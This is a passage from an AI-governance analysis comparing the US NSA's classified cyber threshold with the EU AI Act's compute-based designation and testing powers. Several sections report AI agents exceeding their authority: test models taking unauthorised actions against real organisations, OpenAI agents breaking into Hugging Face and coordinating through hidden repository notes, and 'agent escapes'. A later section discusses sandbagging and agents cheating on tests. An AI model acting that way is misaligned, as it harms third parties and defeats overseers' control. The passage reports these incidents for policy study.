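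Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, arguing that final agency decisions are public records and that the agencies concerned cannot claim executive privilege. No outcome has been reported. Five Democratic senators also wrote to the White House asking for the criteria it uses to assess models, according to 高.

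Semafor observed that companies that were not invited would have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the terms. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the terms to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. This is plausible, but it is too early for evidence that any developer has lost business this way. Being left out also has a benefit, since a company that is not expected to submit its model faces no 30-day review.

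Trusted partners' early access to a powerful model is worth money, and a government that helps to hand it out in private could favour its friends. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party getting a model before an election and the other not. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria or a published list, outsiders could not tell if it had. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, likewise objected that the public would not learn the reasoning behind any decision.

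Secrecy also affects which models officials find, because developers can't check their models against a classified threshold as they could with a public compute limit. A developer has to suspect that its model might qualify and then ask. The largest companies employ cyber specialists, test their models for cyber skills and already talk to the government. A smaller company might meet the threshold without noticing, and the order doesn't require anyone to look for such cases. This gap is probably small while only a few companies can build the strongest models, but it will grow as others catch up.

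### What a cyber threshold selects

A threshold based on measured cyber capability can select a dangerous model whatever its size or training cost. If a developer uses clever training to make a small model much better at hacking, a compute threshold will miss it, but a well-designed cyber test should catch it. A cyber threshold also suits the government's aim of giving covered models early to defenders, who can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Early access to a model that is good at designing toxins would help defenders less, because people's vulnerability to toxins can't be fixed the way software flaws can.

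GPT-6 Astra is a likely candidate for designation. OpenAI classed it as the first model to reach the company's highest level of cyber risk, and it passed UK AISI's Zero Energy test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed that test, but the US government had still asked OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 launch. If officials later based the threshold on the same level of concern, it is well below the capability needed to pass Zero Energy. However, the request came five weeks before the framework was finished, so it is weak evidence of where the threshold lies.

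Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how the NSA runs the test. Measured cyber ability depends partly on the token cap, so the same model could be above the threshold with a high cap and below it with a low one. The public does not know what cap the NSA uses, or whether it tests models with their safeguards switched off.

A fixed threshold will also select more models each year. If the length of cyber tasks that new models can complete doubles every d months, a type of model that now manages only 1/k of the task length at the threshold will reach it after

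t = d × log₂(k)

months. With k = 8, that is a year if d is four months, or two years if d is eight. The NSA would then have to review a growing number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would release some models from review that are as dangerous as they ever were, although by then defenders might have adapted. The "state-of-the-art" condition reported by Axios has the same effect, because yesterday's best model drops out as soon as a better one arrives.

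The test may incidentally select some models that are dangerous in other ways, because general-purpose models that are very good at hacking are often good at science too. But it would miss a specialised model that designs proteins and cannot write code. The 2026 order has no separate benchmark for chemical and biological misuse, which Biden's order covered with the separate compute limit for biological models. If the framework's reported reference to national security risks includes such misuse, officials have not revealed how they would measure it.

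A capability score also doesn't measure what a model does without being told to. In UK AISI's cyber evaluations in July, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets. The threshold would treat two models with the same score alike, even though they could behave very differently in that situation.

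A review shortly before launch can miss harm from internal deployment. OpenAI's researchers traced the July attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents working with an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The order lets developers approach the government about models still under development, but the reported request for near-final versions makes officials less likely to see models that early.

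### The threshold and CAISI's testing

CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones, and a model does not have to cross a threshold first. The NSA's process is narrower but has more serious consequences, since a designation can lead to a government review and a controlled release to trusted partners. For an American model with strong biological capabilities and weak cyber ones, a CAISI test may be the only government check before release.

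The order does not name CAISI, and neither its text nor the published terms of CAISI's agreements explain how the order's framework fits with CAISI's testing. Semafor reported before the August briefing that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, which suggests that officials meant to build on existing tests. The same evaluators may end up carrying out both, because CAISI's agreements allow classified testing and evaluators from several agencies take part. Developers may instead have to complete separate reviews with CAISI and the NSA in the month before launch.

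CAISI and the classified process have been moving closer together. The June halt to CAISI's published assessments removed the public's main source of American test results just as the secret process began. Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to whom CAISI's leaders were reportedly going to answer, are also among the officials the NSA Director must consult about the threshold. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA's own AI security centre and CISA jointly published guidance on handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) lists ten practices, including strict limits on network access and the means to shut an agent down quickly. The practices are voluntary and apply to training and evaluation, so a developer can follow them long before it has a model to submit.

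## Compute-based designation in the European Union

The European Union still regulates models by a public compute threshold, an approach the United States abandoned in January 2025. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the one in Biden's order. A company whose model exceeds it must meet the AI Act's stricter duties, including a duty to evaluate the model. The AI Office is not required to test models that exceed the threshold, and by early December 2026 it had not announced testing any model.

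### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The Act's stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it (European Commission's online text of the Act).

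The definition changes as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it, which Article 51 requires it to do when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, cites more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change and adds that benchmarks should supplement the threshold. In the text as amended to 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

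Under Article 52, a provider (a company that puts a model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the limit or learning that the model will cross it. The company usually knows before the model crosses the limit because, as Recital 112 notes, it has to reserve computing capacity for a large training run in advance. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines ask providers to estimate the total compute before they start the main training run. If that run takes three months and safety work takes another two, the Office could know about a model more than four months before its launch. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to such early warning.

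With its notification, a provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to substantiate the argument, and the model stays in the class if the Commission is not persuaded. For example, a company might argue that it used its compute inefficiently and that its model is far behind the best models on every benchmark. More companies will be able to make this argument as the frontier moves further above 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the Commission raises the threshold first. No successful rebuttal appears to be public.

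The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, which is designation in the strict sense. It can do this when a provider has failed to notify it of a model, or when a model below the limit has equivalent capabilities or impact. For the second case it applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
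- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The list covers both capability and reach, as UK AISI's 2024 criteria do, and neither set of criteria is weighted. The Commission could use the list to designate a small general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at hacking, but not a model that only designs proteins, because the class is limited to general-purpose models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary by the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, gives the working test for a general-purpose model: at least 10²³ FLOP of training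 compute, the ability to generate language, images or video, and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines allow exceptions both for models that meet the test and for models that don't.

A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only after six months and with new, detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

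Outside experts can also prompt a designation. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel held a special meeting about models escaping control on 9 October 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel does not appear to have issued a public alert.

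Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A full list would show outsiders which models the Office could choose from. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has ever published a comparable list.

### Working out the compute

The estimate of training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens needs an adjustment for many current models. A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so the formula becomes

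FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where the active parameters are those that process any one token. A model with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, costs about as much per token to train as an ordinary model with 49 billion.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is an ordinary model in this sense and uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

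6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of Biden's threshold. The table shows how many tokens models of different sizes need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---:|---:|
| 405 billion | about 4 trillion |
| 100 billion | about 17 trillion |
| 49 billion | about 34 trillion |
| 20 billion | about 83 trillion |

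A developer can therefore stay below the limit with a model that has very many parameters, as long as few of them are active at once.

Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware:

FLOP ≈ chips × seconds of training × peak speed per chip × average utilisation

Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B on Nvidia's H100 processors, which have a peak speed of roughly 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At constant peak speed, they would have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The two methods agree if the chips averaged 35% of peak speed. People outside the company are uncertain of the actual percentage; 30% would give 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 45% would give 4.9 × 10²⁵.

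The guidelines accept either method if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't change whether Llama 3.1 is over the limit, but it can for a model near the limit. A company that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit.

The compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts towards the legal total, at about two FLOP per active parameter for each token generated. For example, training a model with 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using a larger model, with 400 billion active parameters, to generate two trillion of those tokens adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total just over the 10²⁵ threshold. An outsider who knew only the trained model's size and the number of training tokens would estimate that it was below the threshold.

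### Fine-tuned and modified models

Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company that further trains somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that cutoff is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot find out how much compute went into a systemic-risk model, the cutoff is instead a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

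The one-third compute threshold spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own customers from duties they could not meet. But almost no modification that makes a model more dangerous uses close to a third of the model's training compute. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company that did this and published the result would not become a regulated provider under the rule. The original developer remains responsible for the model it released, and an open licence does not exempt a systemic-risk model from the stricter duties.

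The guidelines treat a model that its provider trains further as the same model. Updates therefore remain subject to the duties that applied to the first version, but the Office does not necessarily receive a new notification when an update makes the model much more capable.

### How many models are above the limit

In December 2024 the Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers. These counts are estimates because many companies disclose neither the size of their models nor how much data they used. The model count is also well over a year old, so the true number must now be considerably higher.

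Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. They expect between 45 and 148 of these to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP as well. They projected how much compute developers would devote to training and how they would divide it among models of different sizes. The forecast depends on spending on compute continuing to grow and on developers continuing to use much of that compute for training. If they used more of it to run models instead, fewer models would cross the threshold.

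The AI Office could not test that many models thoroughly. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). At eleven full tests a year, the central estimate for UK AISI, testing even 103 models would take more than nine years, and many would be obsolete long before then. Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of new models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 a year, close to the number UK AISI has been testing.

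The limit was designed to decide which companies have extra duties, and a few hundred models is a manageable number for that purpose. As a list of models for a government to test, it would already need a second criterion to shorten it. The Office has published no such criterion. (Whether compute is a good guide to risk in the first place is a separate question.)

### What the developer has to do

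Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must take place before the model first goes on the market, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks providers must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list is much broader than the NSA's cyber threshold and somewhat broader than UK AISI's mandate.

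Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the duties that apply therefore depend on a model's release date as well as its developer.

The law is less clear about who must do the testing. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Steptoe reads the Act as allowing either internal or independent external testing. Steptoe is probably closer to the wording, since it is the voluntary Code of Practice that explicitly calls for outside evaluators. But the Commission enforces the law, and Virkkunen's remark suggests that it may not accept internal tests alone for the strongest models.

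### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to systemic-risk models. A company can sign the Code to help show that it complies with the Act, but signing does not replace any legal duty.

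Under the safety chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves. Signatories can skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, they must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, to study it in use.

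The developer picks the evaluator and makes the first judgment on whether an exception applies, which gives it an obvious opportunity to describe a new model as no riskier than the last one. The AI Office receives the developer's safety report and can challenge that claim, but it would need enough expertise to recognize a false one.

The Commission's list of signatories to the Code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Amazon also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

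A model stays in the systemic-risk class even if its developer refuses to sign the Code. Meta and the Chinese developers must show by other means that they meet the same duties, and under the July 2025 guidelines, companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and access to their models. The practical difference for testing is that OpenAI has promised to use outside evaluators and Meta has not.

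The Office is now working out who should count as a suitable evaluator. It has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and on 27 November 2026 it announced another workshop, to be held in January 2027, on "embedded" evaluators. These are outsiders with long-term, employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The announcement, *Call for participants*, raises the questions of whether a regulator such as the Office should grade evaluators, whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. Grading evaluators would give the Office some influence over tests that it lacks the staff to run.

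### When the AI Office can test a model itself

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying, if the information the company has supplied is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

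*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how the Commission can evaluate a company's model. The Commission can require access to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and permission to inspect and modify the system while it is running. This access can extend to everything the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. On paper, this is deeper access than the published terms of the British and American agreements provide, and the developer cannot lawfully refuse it.

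The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It must consider their independence, including any contracts with a provider during at least the previous 12 months, and the company being evaluated can object to a choice. These rules may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators. Apollo Research and METR, for example, now have assessment agreements with OpenAI. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, also sits in a personal capacity on the scientific panel, whose members the Commission can appoint as evaluators without an open call. Apollo's agreement would count against him in any evaluation of an OpenAI model. It could also count against him in evaluations of other companies' models, because the rules cover contracts with "any other provider".

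These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release, and a worrying test result would not be enough without a suspected breach of the law.

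The procedure suits an investigation better than a routine test before launch. To evaluate a model for compliance, the Office must ask for information, find the answer insufficient, consult the Board and adopt a decision that sets a deadline for access. An evaluation on the second ground is quicker because the Office does not have to show that the company's answers were inadequate. The Office might finish before release if it began work when it received an early notification, but probably not if it waited for a problem to emerge.

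### No announced tests so far

Before August 2026, the Office depended on offers from companies. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but had not yet discussed access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for access. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. No published result shows that the AI Office tested either model.

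In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models directly, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by Heise. The Commission would not discuss particular models. The Office may have run tests without announcing them, but the September statement suggests its facilities were not yet ready.

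The Office began enforcement by requesting information. On 26 August a spokesman confirmed that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the clearest account of what the requests covered, although the date it gives for them, 29 August, must be too late. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to the 30-odd companies, which had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office.

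Virkkunen said that the requests left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Office therefore seems to have chosen companies partly because it knew less about them. It could ask most of the safety questions only about models in the regulated class, but nothing suggests that it ranked companies by compute.

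After that, the Office chose where to look in response to the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had reached three outside organisations during tests. According to a Euronews account relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

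The replies arrived on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The two companies became the first targets even though both had signed the Code.

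### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers argue that this exemption puts the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents beyond the Act's reach, Constantin reported. If they are right, the exemption would also weaken the Office's power to test models before release, because a company could answer a demand for access by saying that the model is still in development.

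The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 52 requires a company to notify it as soon as the company knows a model will cross the compute limit, which can be before training starts. The duties for systemic-risk models also cover risks that arise from their development, according to KultureGeek. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption would also protect a company less if it was testing a model that customers already used.

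A duty to announce a future model does not necessarily give the Office a right to examine it. Companies must evaluate a model before putting it on the market, so the Office can certainly check afterwards whether they did so properly. It is much less certain that the Office can run its own test on a model that nobody outside the company has yet used. The proceedings Bloomberg reported could be the first to settle this, and any Commission decision could then go to the EU's courts.

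## How well compute, capability, company size and use predict which models need testing

Training compute, measured capability, company size and number of users each pick out a different set of models, and each misses some dangerous ones. An institute needs a criterion that it can apply before release, that developers cannot easily avoid, and that misses few dangerous models without including many harmless ones. Nobody can calculate exact error rates for these criteria, because most models have never been thoroughly tested and so are not known to be dangerous or harmless. The evidence is limited to individual cases, forecasts and reasoning about how developers build models.

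### The 2024 case for training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute was the best available first filter. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, or loss. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, because people can misuse a more capable model in more ways and will rely on it more. These links are loose, so they called compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

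A simple calculation shows how much accuracy such a chain can lose. Suppose each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8, the relationships are linear, and each quantity affects risk only through the next one. The correlation between compute and risk is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk between models.

Heim and Koessler preferred compute anyway. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data. They estimated that, at 2024 rental prices, the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, so a threshold in that range would spare universities and most start-ups. They also thought developers would have little incentive to stay below the threshold, since using less compute would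 produce a weaker model.

They did not want regulators to choose safety measures based on compute. Crossing the compute limit would bring a model to the regulator's attention, and tests would then show what it could do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and assigns different purposes to compute, capability and risk thresholds.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticized compute thresholds in the same year. She argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes. Heim and Koessler replied that she had identified real problems but had given too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, which serve as a first filter and so can be crude. They disagreed mainly about speed,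 with Heim and Koessler expecting the link to weaken gradually over a long period and Hooker expecting fixed numbers to go out of date quickly.

### How compute has held up since

Hooker has been closer to right about the speed. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, as researchers find better architectures and training methods. If the factor is g, the compute needed falls tenfold in

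t = ln 10 / ln g

years. That is about 25 months if g is 3, and under seven months if g is 60.

The high estimate is hard to believe as a lasting rate. If it had held since the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a single Nvidia H100 processor could now match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from that time after less than a month of training. Even the low estimate is a problem for a fixed threshold, because it implies that a developer can now match such a model with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

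The first model to acquire a new dangerous skill will probably still be an expensive one above the compute limit, because better methods also help developers with large budgets. The limit is more likely to miss models that acquire the same skill a year or two later.

Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then have to oversee many more developers. Even at the present EU threshold, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above it by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler recognised that better algorithms are a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it. One option they described is a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That would keep the number of models manageable, but, as with a rising cyber threshold, older models would no longer be covered while still dangerous.

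Another measure is "effective compute", which multiplies the compute used in training by the efficiency gain from better methods. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using methods five times as efficient as those of a reference year, would count as 2 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using this measure. Researchers do not agree on how to measure efficiency, a regulator can measure it only after training, and the result may reveal a company's trade secrets.

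### Distillation and compute spent on answers

Distillation means training a small model on a large model's outputs so that it acquires much of the large model's skill. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), this "decouples" what a deployed model can do from the original training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation as one way for developers to stay below a threshold.

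Whether a distilled model crosses a compute threshold depends on which compute counts. Suppose a student model with 20 billion active parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by a teacher with 400 billion active parameters. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the teacher's tokens takes 8 × 10²³, for a total of 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer also had to count the compute used to train the teacher, the student would probably exceed the threshold.

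*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting teacher models but not open resources. If open resources include open-weight models, a developer could distil from a powerful one without adding that model's training compute to the total. The paper also warns that developers can game rules that leave out discarded experiments or repeated computation, because much of the work then goes uncounted.

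Compute spent after training creates a larger gap. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, most leading developers have built models that reason at length before answering, and such models do better on many tasks when they have more computing power to work with. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the effect:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

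An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and inference is the computing a model does when someone uses it. If a user gives a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP 10,000 times the usual compute for a task, the rule puts its performance at the level of a model trained with

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP

which is almost 10²⁷. The model would be far below the EU limit and would perform like one far above it.

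Ord adds that many methods reach a plateau, beyond which extra compute does nothing. The plateaus have been moving, though, and OpenAI had already shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. The gains are greatest on tasks whose solutions are easy to verify, such as mathematics and programming. Success at hacking is often easy to verify too, since an attempt to get into a system either works or fails, and UK AISI's experiments with higher token caps fit that pattern. Advice on making a toxin is harder to check without a laboratory, so extra compute may help less there.

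Heavy use of compute also makes a model expensive to run, which limits how often an attacker could use it. This limit may be weak for cyberattacks, because GPT-6.2 Astra could take over UK AISI's Zero Energy network for $168 a run.

A compute limit can miss a capable model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that month, would have covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million of compute. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

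Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later training usually added about 1%. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by mid-2025 industry observers estimated later training at 10 to 20% of total training compute and expected the share to grow. Caputo (2025) and Ord cited reports that ever-larger pre-training runs were bringing disappointing gains. The EU rule, which counts later training and synthetic data, fits this shift better than Heim and Koessler's advice. But even a complete count could miss large gains, because the extra training that teaches a model to make use of longer reasoning can take little compute.

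Regulators could try to set a limit on inference compute instead. Ord notes that this would depend on how somebody uses the model, whereas the present limits apply to the model itself. He suggests a possible compromise, with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for all models and a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for those trained to benefit from long reasoning. Most leading models are now trained this way, so in practice this would be close to a general limit of 10²⁴, which many more models would exceed. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a limit on inference compute would weaken over time, as a training limit does, because better algorithms also reduce the compute a capable model needs to answer.

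A developer can now stay below a training-compute threshold without giving up much capability, which was not generally true when Heim and Koessler wrote, so a low compute figure is no longer a good reason to ignore a model. A high figure is still a good reason to look at one, because compute gives early warning of large new projects. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends the use of compute on roughly those grounds, as an easy but imperfect way to identify models in advance.

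### Capability and the problem of circularity

Capability is more closely related to risk than compute is, and it reflects everything that went into a model, including clever training and distillation. But an institute has to test a model's capability to learn whether the model needs testing.

A benchmark trigger orders a thorough test when a model passes a fixed score on a standard set of tasks, or beats the best earlier model. A trend trigger compares the model with a forecast. It can take the form

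test in depth if S > F + kσ

where S is the model's score, F is the score that the trend predicts for its release date, σ is the typical error of the forecast, and k is a number that the institute chooses. If the trend predicts 50%, the typical error is five points and k is 2, any score above 60% leads to a deeper test.

A trend trigger flags only departures from the trend, so it misses a model that is exactly as dangerous as predicted, even though such a model could be very dangerous if the trend is steep. A fixed score would catch that model but, like the NSA's threshold, would catch more models every year. A rule that flags only new records will miss a second model that scores just below the first, even if its developer publishes the weights.

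Both triggers need a score, which the institute can get in three ways. It can screen models with light automated tests, as UK AISI's pilot scheme does. It can rely on the developer's own results, which are available earlier, but the developer chooses how to produce and report them. Or it can forecast the score from compute and past trends, but the forecast then shares the weaknesses of compute as a predictor. UK AISI wrongly predicted that no model would solve Zero Energy in 2026, which shows the danger of skipping a test because of a forecast.

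An illustrative calculation shows what a light screen can do. Suppose developers release 30 frontier models in a year, three of them dangerous. The screen flags 80% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 20% of the harmless ones. It will flag on average

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 27 = 7.8

models, which is within the estimated capacity of 11 full tests a year. Over two years it will miss about one dangerous model. If the institute adds a second, independent screen with the same accuracy and follows up a flag from either, it will catch 96% of the dangerous models, but it will have to test nearly 13 models in depth. Fewer misses therefore mean more full tests, unless the screens themselves improve.

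In practice, capability screens are probably more likely to miss a skill than to falsely detect one. Heim and Koessler wrote that it is hard to prove a model lacks a capability, because small changes in a prompt can produce very different results. Low limits on the number of tokens a model can use also hide skills. False alarms happen when a model has seen the test questions during training or an agent cheats.

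A developer that runs its own tests can avoid a capability trigger more easily than a compute limit. It can select favourable tests, make little effort to bring out the model's best performance, or train the model to do badly on a known benchmark. Heim and Koessler discuss "sandbagging", in which a company, or the model itself, deliberately underperforms. Secret tasks, such as the NSA's, make this harder.

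Lawmakers could instead base the trigger on a dangerous tendency, such as persistently deceiving people. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early for this, because researchers still disagree about how to measure such tendencies and what the experiments show. Such behaviour is also most likely to emerge during training, when it is hardest to assess.

The case for capability testing is stronger than it was in 2024, when Heim and Koessler described dangerous-capability evaluation as a new field whose first paper was about a year old. UK AISI now has dozens of cyber tests and results from many generations of models for comparison. Forecasts of capability made before training are still unreliable, but a light test of a nearly finished model is feasible whenever the developer allows access.

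### Company size

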